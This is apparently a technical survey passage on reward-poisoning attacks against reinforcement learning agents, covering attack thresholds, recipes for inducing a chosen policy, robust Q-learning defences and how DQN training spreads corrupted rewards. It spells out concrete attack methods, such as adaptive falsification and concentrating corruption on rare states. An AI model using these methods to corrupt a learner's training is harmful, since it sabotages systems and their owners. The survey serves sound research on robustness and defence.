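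Huang and Zhu derived the same number differently. They looked for the table closest to Q* that ranks every target action first. Its distance from Q* is half the largest gap, because the smallest change that closes a gap moves each entry half the gap toward the other. By their theorem on values, the rewards must change by at least (1 − γ) times that distance. They call the set of reward changes below this size the robust region.

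One example is a reservoir with three water levels and a valve that feeds a turbine. In terms of rewards, with γ = 0.8, the correct policy opens the valve at the high and middle levels and shuts it at the low one. At the high level, opening the valve has a value of 26.61 and keeping it shut has a value of −8.71. The gap is 35.32, so the threshold is (1 − 0.8) × 35.32/2 = 3.53. An attacker who wants to make the reservoir overflow by keeping the valve shut at the high level cannot succeed with reward changes smaller than 3.53.

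Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the threshold tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's Δ is a fixed amount. It would not help against an attacker who can falsify a sensor reading by five per cent before the learner's software computes the reward from it.

### What it takes to induce a chosen policy

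No attack can succeed within the safe threshold, but one that crosses it may still fail. The threshold is based on a worst case in which the attacker pushes one action's value to the top of its range and another's to the bottom at the same time. This is often impossible because both values depend on many of the same later rewards.

Huang and Zhu found the exact condition for consistent falsification. Let v†(s) be the value, under the false rewards, of following the target policy forever from state s. The learner settles on the target policy if and only if, for every state s and every action a that the target policy does not choose there,

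$$\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v^\dagger(s')<v^\dagger(s)$$

The left side is the value of departing from the target policy once and then returning to it, so the condition is that no single departure improves on following the policy. An attacker who can set every reward to any value can always meet this condition, and can therefore teach any policy. They choose rewards for the target actions, compute v†, and then make the rewards for all the other actions low enough.

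When reward changes are limited in size, the condition gives the smallest Δ that is enough for an attack to succeed. For the overflowing reservoir, this is about 17.7, five times the safe threshold of 3.53. Between these two values, no consistent falsification succeeds, but neither theorem rules out an attack that changes over time.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler attack that needs no optimisation. The attacker starts with the correct Q-values, raises those of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers those of the other actions in the same states by the same amount, and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards that would produce the new values. Each reward changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) because of the change to its own Q-value, plus at most γΔ/(1 + γ) because of the change to the next state's value, for a total of at most Δ. The attack reverses the ranking whenever Δ exceeds (1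 + γ)g/2, where g is the largest gap to reverse. When γ is close to 1, this threshold is roughly g, so an attacker who can change each reward by slightly more than the action gap can always succeed this way. The safe threshold is lower by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, there is therefore a very wide range of Δ for which neither formula determines whether an attack can succeed.

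An attacker who can corrupt the rewards in only a few states, perhaps through one hacked sensor, may still control the agent's choices in other states, because those choices can lead to the corrupted rewards. Huang and Zhu proved a sufficient condition for this that depends only on γ, the transition probabilities and the target policy. If some pattern of false rewards in the corrupted states would, by itself, favour the target action in every untouched state, the attacker can multiply that pattern by a large enough number to outweigh the true rewards in the untouched states, whatever they are.

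In the reservoir example, an attacker who can falsify rewards only when the reservoir is full can make the agent close the valve there and open it at both lower levels. With Huang and Zhu's true rewards, one false entry is enough. The true reward for opening the valve when the reservoir is full is 5, and by their condition any false value below −112.7 produces this policy. The agent then lets the full reservoir overflow. At the low level, where it should save water, it opens the valve to keep the reservoir from filling again, even though every reward there is true. However, the attacker has to change the one reward by nearly 118, while no true reward exceeds 30 in absolute value.

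These results apply to tabular learning, where an attacker can change the reward for one action without affecting the others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of shared features, so a false reward for one action also affects similar actions. The total change to rewards over training must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker stays within this limit by falsifying rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens less often as the learner adopts that policy. Solving an optimisation problem shows whether false rewards can make every target action better than the alternatives by a clear margin without changing the target actions' own rewards. For some sets of features, no such false rewards exist, and even a standard learner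 with no defence is then safe from attacks within this limit.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested this on linear models learned from three simulated control tasks. The attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of the models they had classed as vulnerable and failed on 88% to 93% of those they had classed as robust. They conclude that the classification also predicts whether attacks succeed in the original, non-linear tasks, although their theory does not guarantee this.

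### Thresholds and experiments in the five-state chain

Zhang and colleagues calculated their thresholds for the five-state chain. Their attacker wants the agent to move left into the wall in state 1 and right in every other state. Their numbers match a chain in which the last step also carries a 0.1 penalty, so entering the goal gives a net reward of 0.9. The action gap in state 1 is then 0.1385, slightly less than the 0.146 used so far. The table also includes the exact limit for consistent falsification, calculated from Huang and Zhu's condition.

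| Δ | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 0.0069 | Below this, the agent eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does |
| 0.103 | Above this, some consistent falsification induces the target policy |
| 0.132 | Above this, Zhang and colleagues' simple recipe induces it |
| 1 | With this much, their hand-built adaptive attack works without hitting its limit, according to simulations |

Zhang and colleagues tested a learner that started with zeros in its table, acted at random a tenth of the time and used a constant learning rate α of 0.9. They counted how many of the first 100,000 steps passed with its Q-values not yet ranking all the attacker's chosen actions first. The count was about 9,430 for the non-adaptive recipe at Δ = 0.2 and about 30 for the hand-built adaptive attack at Δ = 1. After a deep reinforcement learning algorithm improved the adaptive attack, the count fell to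 13.

The adaptive attacks had five times the budget, so these figures alone don't show how much it helps to read the learner's Q-values. Other runs suggest that knowing the Q-values helps only an attacker with enough budget to act on them. Raising Δ to 1 improved the best non-adaptive attacks only slightly, and they remained slow. At Δ = 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

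The non-adaptive attack is slow mainly because the attacker has to wait for the agent's random moves to take it to state 1. The agent starts in state 4, next to the goal, and can learn about the wall only in state 1. A fixed reward that drew the agent left would also teach it to move left in states 2, 3 and 4, where the attacker wants it to move right. An agent that prefers moving right steps left only 5% of the time. From Zhang and colleagues' equations, we can calculate that it needs 20 steps on average to get from state 4 to state 3, another 400 to reach state 2, and another 7,620 to reach state 1. The total is 8,040 steps, which is probably most of the 9,430. Each additional state would make the final stage about 19 times as long.

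The adaptive attack avoids the wait by changing what it teaches as the agent learns. It first rewards the agent for moving left until it reaches state 1, teaches it to hit the wall there, and then teaches it to move right in the other states. In chains of 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2 for every attack, the time off target grew exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack but only linearly for the adaptive ones. Good adaptive attacks are hard to find, however. The same deep learning algorithm never achieved all the target actions when it started from scratch in the longer chains or on a 10-by-10 grid. When it started from the hand-built attack, it succeeded on the harder of two grid tasks in about 500 steps, half as many as the hand-built attack needed.

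All the attacks also worked at Δ = 0.1, below the 0.132 that guarantees success. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their thresholds for feasible attacks are not tight, and the exact limit of 0.103 supports this. But 0.1 is slightly below that limit too, so consistently falsifying rewards by that amount should not hold the target policy in place indefinitely. The attacks may have worked because the runs were limited in length or because the thresholds leave out some detail of the set-up.

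The theorems behind the thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132 require a shrinking step size, but here α is constant at 0.9. This matters little for consistent falsification, because the chain's moves and rewards are deterministic and the table reaches the same fixed point either way. It matters a great deal for the adaptive attack, which calculates how far an entry has to move and divides by α to get the false reward. With α = 0.9, one false reward nearly overwrites the entry, but with α = 0.01, moving it equally far in one step would take a false reward 90 times as large, well beyond Δ = 1. The counts of 30 and 13 therefore describe a learner that updates its values unusually quickly.

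### Large changes that leave the best policy alone

An attack's direction matters just as much as its size, the only measure used so far. In an endless task, the attack that moves the values furthest adds Δ to every reward. This raises every Q-value by the same amount, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes. They were interested in shaping, which means adding hints to the rewards so that an agent learns faster, and they wanted hints that would not change the best policy. Their solution assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds

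$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains the discounted potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole path, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Every Q-value in state s therefore shifts by exactly −Φ(s), and the ranking of the actions there does not change.

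Φ can be arbitrarily large. In the five-state chain, suppose state 2 has a potential of 100 and every other state has 0. Each move into state 2 then carries an extra 90 and each move out of it an extra −100. Both Q-values in state 2 drop by 100, no other Q-value changes, and the agent still walks to the goal. By contrast, adding only 0.2 to the reward for hitting the wall in the previous section made the agent turn around in two states. A defence that looked only for large reward changes would therefore flag the change that left the policy intact and miss the one that altered it.

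Shaping with a fixed potential is harmless only once learning is complete. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it amounts to starting from different Q-values. With this shaping, a learner whose table starts at zero would behave like an unshaped learner that initially valued both actions in state 2 at 100. It could waste a lot of time in that state before it learned otherwise, and if training stopped early, its policy might still be wrong.

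The cancellation also depends on how episodes end. The agent never leaves the final state, so that state's potential never cancels, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that it must therefore be zero. Suppose the goal in the chain has a potential of −3 and all other states have 0. Entering the goal then yields 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7, which is worse than the −1 for wandering forever, so the agent never enters it.

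Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change based on transitions is safe in every environment. A change outside the family may still be harmless in a particular environment. In the chain, for example, an extra 0.1 for hitting the wall is harmless.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of potential-based shaping if the task never ends, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. It raises all Q-values by c/(1 − γ), which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged but can slow learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states with an average reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A learner has to estimate the common offset of about 100 accurately before it can distinguish states whose values differ by only 1 or 2. In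 the paper's experiments, shifting all rewards by a constant made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect a version that subtracts the average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that a large common offset also harms deep reinforcement learning, and that subtracting an estimate of the average reward removes the harm.

When the agent's choices determine how long an episode lasts, adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy, because the agent collects the constant more times in a longer episode. In the five-state chain, where entering the goal is again worth 1, adding c to every reward makes that step worth 1 + c and wandering forever worth −1 + 10c. Once c exceeds 0.222, wandering is better from every state, so the agent avoids the goal. If all episodes last the same number of steps whatever the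 agent does, every policy collects the same extra amount, and the best policy stays the same.

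## What rare but very large reward corruption does to Q-learning

The limit Δ/(1 − γ) does not apply to an attacker who changes only a few rewards but by enormous amounts. The only constraint on such an attacker is the corruption fraction ε. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, proved that for any ε above zero, the attacker can push the values learned by ordinary Q-learning arbitrarily far from the correct ones.

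### Random and chosen records

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly false data, has two standard models of contamination. In the Huber model, each record has an independent probability ε of being corrupted, and the attacker chooses only the false value. In the strong contamination model, the attacker sees all the data and chooses which records to falsify, up to a fraction ε. Maity and Mitra apply that limit throughout training, so after any t rounds the attacker may have falsified at most εt records. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can't falsify any of the first 99 rounds, but one who has falsified nothing through round 990 can falsify all ten rounds from 991 to 1,000.

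The choice of attacker model matters most for state-action pairs that appear rarely in the data. Suppose a log of 100,000 records contains 500 for a particular state and action. With ε = 0.01, a Huber attacker would falsify about five of them. An attacker who can choose which records to falsify could change all 500, using half of the 1,000 changes allowed, and no statistical method could recover the true reward from those records. The 2024 paper rules this out by assuming synchronous sampling, in which the learner receives a fresh reward and next state for every state and action in every round, as if from a simulator. Falsifying 1% of the rounds therefore falsifies only 1% of the rewards for each entry in the table.

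### How 1% of the records can reverse a choice

The Huber model is enough to break ordinary Q-learning. If R(s, a) is the true mean reward and C(s, a) is the mean of the false ones, the mean of the recorded rewards is

$$\tilde R(s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,R(s,a)+\varepsilon\,C(s,a)$$

Maity and Mitra's first theorem shows that Q-learning with a suitably shrinking step size converges to the correct Q-values for an MDP whose rewards are the means of the corrupted rewards. Changing 1% of the rewards by 300 therefore has the same long-run effect as changing all of them by 3.

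The example has five states, but the agent's choice matters only in state 1. Moving left there gives a reward of d, and moving right gives −d. Either move leads with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise to a dead end that gives none. At each step in the rewarding state, the agent stays with probability p and otherwise moves to a dead end. The expected discounted reward from later steps is therefore γp/(1 − γp) whichever way the agent moves, or 0.82 with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

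With probability ε, the attacker replaces the reward for moving left with −C and the reward for moving right with C, where

$$C=\frac{(2-\varepsilon)\,d+\kappa}{\varepsilon}$$

and κ is any positive number the attacker likes. With d = 1, κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, C is 299. The mean recorded reward for moving left is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2.

| Action in state 1 | True reward | Mean recorded reward | Correct Q-value | Learned Q-value |
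|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 | 1.82 | −1.18 |
| Right | −1 | 2 | −0.18 | 2.82 |

Both Q-values are wrong by 2d + κ = 3, and the attacker can make that error arbitrarily large by raising κ. Reversing the choice requires only a C above 99 at ε = 0.01. If the attacker could falsify only one record in a million, a C of one million would be enough.

Averaging causes this failure. A mean gives every record the same weight, so one sufficiently large value can outweigh all the others. Bootstrapping plays no part. The agent never returns to state 1, so the Q-values in the other four states stay correct, and the same mistake would occur with γ = 0.

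A learner with a constant step size periodically ranks the actions wrongly, rather than settling on the wrong values. With α = 0.1, one false round moves the difference between the two Q-values from 2 to −58, and restoring the correct order takes 33 clean rounds. Since about one round in a hundred is false, the ranking would be wrong nearly 30% of the time.

### Adding an earlier state

Bootstrapping spreads the error to states that lead to state 1. Suppose that in state 0, the agent can either stop for a reward of 2 or continue to state 1 for a reward of 0. Continuing is actually worth 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64, so the agent should stop. But the highest learned Q-value in state 1 is 2.82, so continuing appears to be worth 2.54. The agent therefore continues and then moves right, for a true expected return of −0.16, even though every reward recorded in state 0 is correct.

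Both entries in state 1 are wrong by 3, but the maximum there rises only by κ, from 1.82 to 2.82, so the value of continuing rises by only 0.9. An attacker could do more damage in state 0 by using false rewards of 10,199, which would set κ to 100 and raise the value of continuing by 90.

### Replacing each reward with a robust estimate

Maity and Mitra's repair removes the average that caused the problem. The learner no longer uses the reward it has just received. In each round, and for each state and action, it does the following:

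1. It stores the new reward with all the earlier ones for the same state and action.
2. It estimates the mean of the stored rewards with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the highest and lowest values.
3. If the estimate is larger in absolute value than a threshold, it replaces the estimate with the threshold, keeping the sign.
4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with this estimate in place of the reward.

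The trimmed mean is an old idea. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, describe the classical version, which drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The version that Maity and Mitra took from their work splits the data in half. It sorts the first half and finds two cutoffs, one a fraction ζ from the bottom and the other the same fraction from the top. It then averages the second half, after moving any value outside the cutoffs to the nearer one. The fraction is

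$$\zeta=8\varepsilon+\frac{24\,\log(4/\delta_1)}{M}$$

where M is the number of stored rewards and δ₁ is the acceptable probability that this one estimate fails. In the example, ζ is at least 0.08 and only about 1% of the rewards are false, so both cutoffs for moving left equal 1. Every −299 becomes 1, and the estimate is exactly right.

The cutoffs make sense only if ζ is below one half, which is why ε must be below 1/16. With a ten-entry table, 100,000 rounds and an overall failure probability of 5%, each entry needs about 1,080 rewards before the formula gives usable cutoffs, but the threshold in step 3 treats the estimate as reliable after 38.

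The threshold is needed because the trimmed mean can fail in rare cases, and the convergence proof requires Q-values to always stay within fixed limits. The threshold starts at twice r̄, the largest possible true reward, and later depends on how accurate the estimate should be by then. Once enough rewards have accumulated, the estimate always stays within the threshold, with high probability.

For this algorithm, Maity and Mitra proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in the table after T rounds is at most

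$$\frac{d_0}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\bar r\,\log T}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{\log\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}+\frac{\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where d₀ is the largest error at the start and |S||A| is the number of table entries. The first two terms shrink to zero as training continues, at about the rate known for Q-learning on clean data. The last term remains. It depends on how many rewards the attacker falsifies but not on their size, so a false reward of a billion does no more harm than one of 299.

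The constant hidden by the O(·) notation is large. A later paper by the same researchers gives it as 20√3, about 35, for the underlying trimmed mean. A table filled with zeros is never wrong by more than r̄/(1 − γ), so the guarantee improves on that table only if ε is below 1/1,200. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error grows with ε than for estimating its size.

### Where the square root comes from

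When ε is small, an error proportional to √ε is much larger than one proportional to ε. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, and halving the error requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. The 2024 paper argued informally that no algorithm could avoid this term. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026; first posted in September 2025) proved this for rewards with a standard deviation of at most σ but no fixed upper or lower limit.

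The proof uses two tasks that a learner cannot tell apart, each with one state and one action. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the action in the first task gives a reward of 10 about once in 400 tries and 0 otherwise. In the second task, the rare reward is −10. The true mean rewards are about 0.025 and −0.025. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can add false rewards that make the two data sets look identical, with 10 in 0.5% of the records, −10 in another 0.5% and 0 in the rest. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values differ by 0.5, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the tasks, however much data the learner has.

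True rewards of size σ/√ε can occur in about a fraction ε of the records without raising the standard deviation above about σ. They contribute roughly σ√ε to the mean, and a learner cannot tell them from fake rewards inserted by an attacker. A trimmed mean discards them. If an action gives a reward of 100 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise, its true mean is 1, but its trimmed mean will be 0 even when nobody has tampered with the data. This problem does not arise in a game where the only reward is at the goal, as long as the step into the goal gives nearly the same reward each time, because the learner keeps a separate history for that step.

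The lower limit disappears in two easier cases. In the first, the true reward for each state and action is always the same, so σ is zero. Maity and Mitra point out that a simple median then recovers the true reward exactly if most records are clean. Their 2024 example is of this kind. In the second, the learner knows that true rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄ and can clip every recorded reward to that range, as the Atari learner of Mnih and colleagues did in a cruder form. Each false record is then wrong by at most 2r̄, so the mean is wrong by at most 2εr̄ and the Q-values by at most 2εr̄/(1 − γ), which is proportional to ε.

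In the example, clipping at 1 leaves mean rewards of 0.98 and −0.98, and the agent still moves left. The 2024 paper's informal argument for a √ε limit therefore does not hold for rewards with a known range, even though its main theorem assumes such a range. Maity and Mitra considered discarding out-of-range rewards but preferred the trimmed mean because it also works when the true rewards are unbounded.

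### Learning from a single stream of experience

A real agent observes one state and action at a time, and some combinations come up rarely. For this setting, Maity and Mitra developed Robust Async-Q, which assumes Huber contamination. It uses the same trimmed mean but sets any estimate beyond the threshold to 0 instead of capping it. It also sets every reward estimate to 0 during a burn-in period, so the table stays at 0 until the agent has visited every entry often enough.

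The burn-in, during which the learner ignores all rewards, can be long. For a table with ten equally visited entries, a run of 100,000 steps and a failure probability of 5%, their formula gives a burn-in of 11,000 steps. If the agent visited the rarest entry only 1% of the time, the burn-in would last about 110,000 steps, longer than the whole run.

Successive records from one run also resemble each other, which a trimmed mean does not account for, so Maity and Mitra keep only every τ-th record. The gap τ depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the agent's starting point stops mattering. With a mixing time of 10 in the run above, the learner would keep one record in 220.

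The error that remains after long training is proportional to σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited entry. The algorithm requires λ, the mixing time and either ε or an upper bound on it as inputs. One variant does not require the size or noise level of the true rewards, because its threshold eventually grows past any fixed limit. All the guarantees assume that a fixed policy collects the data and tries every action in every state, whereas an online DQN changes its policy as it learns.

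The first experiments used a grid world with 25 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.7. The attacker subtracted 10,000 from the reward in 0.1% to 1% of the records. Ordinary Q-learning produced very large errors, while Robust Async-Q came close to the correct values. At 1%, the attack lowers every mean reward by 100 and every Q-value by 333, whereas the correct values are at most about 33. But as the previous section explained, subtracting the same amount from every mean reward doesn't change the ranking of actions in an endless task. These experiments therefore show that the attack causes huge errors in the values, but not that it would change the best policy.

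The later tests targeted particular events in standard small tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal worth 1, and the attacker replaced 10% to 30% of the goal rewards with penalties between −10 and −10⁹. Replacing 10% of them with −10 is enough to make the average reward for reaching the goal negative. The robust learner's policy stayed closer to the best policy than the ordinary learner's.

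Maity and Mitra warn that bootstrapping can spread one such outlier to many earlier states. If the outlier is a huge penalty at the goal, the maximum in the target limits the damage. Earlier states lose the value of the goal, but their values do not fall by a billion. The maximum does not limit the damage from their attack on CliffWalking, because that attack replaces the penalty for stepping off a cliff with a large positive reward. The attack also makes the total reward recorded in training look good while the agent's behaviour gets worse, so they judged each policy by running it in a clean copy of the task.

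These tests do not check the theory directly, because the researchers must have set the cutoffs without using the published formula. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a ζ of more than 1, which would put the cutoff past the end of the list.

### False rewards and false next states together

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) considers an attacker who can falsify the next state as well as the reward. A record's reward is false with probability ε_R, and its next state is false with probability ε_Y. The starting state and action are always true.

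The new algorithm divides training into long epochs and freezes the Q-table during each one. For every state and action, it collects the recorded rewards and the frozen table's highest Q-value in each recorded next state. At the end of the epoch, it takes a trimmed mean of the rewards and an ordinary average of the next-state values, after clipping them to a known range. It then updates the whole table once. The error that remains is proportional to the larger of

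$$\frac{\tilde\sigma\,\varepsilon_Y}{(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon_R}}{1-\gamma}$$

where σ̃ is the larger of σ and the limit on the mean rewards. False next states contribute ε_Y and not its square root because the attacker can only name a state that exists, and the values of those states lie within known limits. Those limits are proportional to 1/(1 − γ), however, and bootstrapping multiplies the error by the same factor again. If both probabilities are 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two fractions are 100 and 10 before the σ factors, so a false next state can be the greater danger despite the better power of ε.

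The factor 1/λ no longer appears in either term, and with false rewards alone the result matches the lower limit up to a constant. Maity and Mitra attribute the improvement to the batches, which make each update less noisy. The old factor may have come partly from the earlier proof, which counts a possible reward error at every training step, even though an entry changes only when the agent visits it. Maity and Mitra also note that the improvement depends on the Huber model, in which the attacker cannot save false records for a rarely visited state.

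Batching needs a lot of data. For a table with ten equally visited entries, γ = 0.9 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem applies only to runs of about 4.5 million steps or more, in which the algorithm would update the table 307 times. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows both corruption probabilities and that each step's starting state is drawn independently. According to the paper, however, the method for correlated records extends to this case.

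The experiments used 100 states and 40 actions, with false rewards of −10⁶ or −10⁸ and random false next states. The new algorithm again came close to the correct values, while ordinary Q-learning did not. The longest epoch in a comparison of epoch lengths was 10,000 steps. If that comparison used the same task, the agent visited each of the 4,000 table entries an average of 2.5 times per epoch, and the theory would require epochs of about two million steps.

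### What stands in the way of a robust DQN

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) gives the closest result for learners that generalise between states. It covers a learner that estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features. Under Huber contamination, an attacker can make the ordinary version converge to any set of weights. The robust version uses a median of means, which averages the data in groups and takes the median of the group averages. Its mean squared error falls to a level proportional to ε, or √ε before squaring. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on that dependence.

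That proof requires the update to be linear in the weights, but Q-learning's maximum over actions and neural networks are both nonlinear. The proofs for tabular Q-learning instead rely on a Bellman update with the true mean rewards shrinking the largest error in the table by a factor of γ. A network's training step is not guaranteed to do this, because changing the weights for one state also changes the estimates for others. All three Q-learning papers leave function approximation to future work.

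A more practical obstacle is that the repair needs many rewards for the same state and action. An agent that takes camera images as input may never receive exactly the same image twice, and the trimmed mean of one reward is just that reward. The learner could pool rewards from similar states, but it would need to know which states have similar true rewards, which is part of what it is trying to learn. The algorithms also store past rewards for every table entry, either from the whole run or from the current epoch.

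Even for tabular Q-learning, these guarantees do not cover an attacker who can edit chosen records in an ordinary log. The 2024 theorem lets the attacker choose when to corrupt rewards, but it requires a reward for every state and action in every round. The later theorems allow some states and actions to appear more often than others, but they assume that corruption occurs at random times. An attacker with write access to a replay buffer could concentrate all the corruption on one rare state.

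## How the neural network, replay buffer and target network change the spread

In tabular Q-learning, a false reward can affect other Q-values only through bootstrapped targets. In a DQN, it can also affect them through the network's weights, which all Q-values share. A DQN also trains on old records from a replay buffer and computes its targets from an older copy of the network, so an error may take effect long after the false record arrives. Except for the experiments on deliberately corrupted offline data at the end of this section, nearly all measurements of these effects come from studies of ordinary training error or random noise, so we can only infer what they imply for poisoning.

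### One update changes many Q-values

A network has no separate entries, so a training step changes the weights, and the weights change everything else. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out the size of the side effect. If the learner trains on a record for state s and action a with TD error δ, the Q-value of any other pair (s̄, ā) changes by about

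$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\approx\alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

The gradient ∇Q(s, a) lists how strongly Q(s, a) responds to each weight. The inner product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is negative if raising one Q-value lowers the other, and zero if the two share no weights, which is always the case for different entries in a table.

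The formula is exact when the value is a weighted sum of features, because the gradient is then the list of features. Suppose each state has two features, α is 0.1, and a false reward in state A produces a TD error of 10. The update multiplies A's features by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and adds the result to the weights.

| State | Features | Inner product with A | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | +2 |
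| B | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (2, 1) | 3 | +3 |
| E | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The value of state D changes more than that of state A, where the false reward occurred, even though the agent may never have visited D and D need not be near A in the environment.

In a neural network the formula holds only for small steps, and a large false reward causes a large one. Achiam and colleagues list large steps as a way training can fail, because the resulting changes may have little to do with the targets. The inner products also change as the network learns, so the formula is a poor guide to a whole training run even though it describes a single small step well. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that analyses based on these inner products normally rest on assumptions that don't match common reinforcement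 learning practice.

How much a real DQN generalises in this way is less clear than the example suggests. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how an update on one step of an Atari game changed the squared TD error up to 30 steps before and after it. When they trained the network toward fixed values from an expert network, the update also reduced the error at neighbouring steps. With Q-learning the reduction was less than a tenth as large, and with RMSProp, the optimiser in the original DQN, the error rose slightly. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracked a single state-action pair in a small task. When the pair was in the training batch, its Q-value moved by an average of 0.07 or 0.10, depending on the direction of the TD error. When it was not, the Q-value moved by an average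 of 0.0003.

These results suggest that a DQN can behave more like a table than you would expect from its shared weights, in which case a false reward would spread mainly through the targets. But large changes in opposite directions can also average to near zero. Bengio and colleagues also looked only at moments close together in time, not at similar-looking screens elsewhere in the game.

### When an error grows without limit

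The limit Δ/(1 − γ) from tabular Q-learning depends on clean updates shrinking the largest error. When states share weights, clean updates can enlarge that error instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a classic example that has two states and one weight, w. State 1 has an estimated value of w and leads to state 2, which has an estimated value of 2w and almost always leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0.

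Suppose w starts at 0, and one record for state 1 contains a false reward of 10. With α = 0.1, w rises to 1. If the learner then trains only on clean records of state 1, with γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. This is higher than state 1's current value of w, so each update raises w by 8%. Raising w also raises the value of state 2, which raises the next target. After 100 clean updates, w is about 2,200 and the value of state 2 is about 4,400. In a table, the same 100 updates would have nearly eliminated the error, and even a false reward of 10 in every record could not have moved any value by more than 100.

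Each update on state 2 pulls the weight w back down by about 4%, so the learner needs at least two of them for every update on state 1. An agent that learns from each step as it happens would get far more than two, because it keeps returning to state 2, but a learner that draws both states equally often would average only one.

Growth of this kind usually requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data whose mix of states and actions differs from what the current policy would produce. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. A DQN has all three, and its data is off-policy because its buffer holds records from many older policies. Removing the off-policy data usually helps, although the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example of divergence with on-policy data.

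Achiam and colleagues derived a condition that rules out such growth when the inner products are constant. For each state-action pair, they add up how strongly the records of all other pairs affect its Q-value, weighted by how often those records appear. This total must be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the effect of the pair's own records, or about 0.5% of it at γ = 0.99. They call the condition extremely restrictive. The tabular argument therefore covers only networks that generalise very little, although a network that violates the condition may still be stable.

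The false reward in the two-state example only started the growth, and any other nonzero weight would also have started it. If DQNs diverged this easily, they would diverge without an attacker. To measure how often DQNs diverge, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 100. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100.

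Value estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but in many they exceeded 100. This happened in 61% of runs without a target network, and the rate was 94% with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets, which bootstrap less. It was slightly more common with larger networks. Estimates often passed a million and later fell back below 100. In a few runs the agent played well with values around 1,000, presumably because it still ranked actions roughly correctly.

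None of these runs contained a false reward. They suggest that a DQN can greatly amplify an error and later recover, but they do not measure how often a poisoned reward would trigger this. Poisoning is also harder to spot because impossibly high Q-values are common in training on clean data.

Errors are especially hard to remove from the values of states that appear in targets but that the learner never trains on. In a table, such states keep their initial values. In a network, their values drift with every update to similar states, and no record corrects them. Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, tested this in a simulated pinball game. They reduced 1,000 transitions to about 100 isolated ones, so most of the states that supplied the targets had no records of their own, and the learner diverged. A second learner had records that each covered ten steps and began where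 the previous one ended. It used the same states for its targets but also trained on them, and it learned the correct values.

Training on a state too rarely can have a similar effect. *DisCor* gives the example of a seven-state tree with rewards only at the ends of the branches. Some states share features, so an update to one changes the others. Every episode starts at the root, so the learner trains on the root most often and on each branch end least often. Wrong values at the ends produce wrong targets higher up, and training on those targets can also spoil values that were already correct. The same imbalance would presumably help errors from a false reward at the end of a branch spread.

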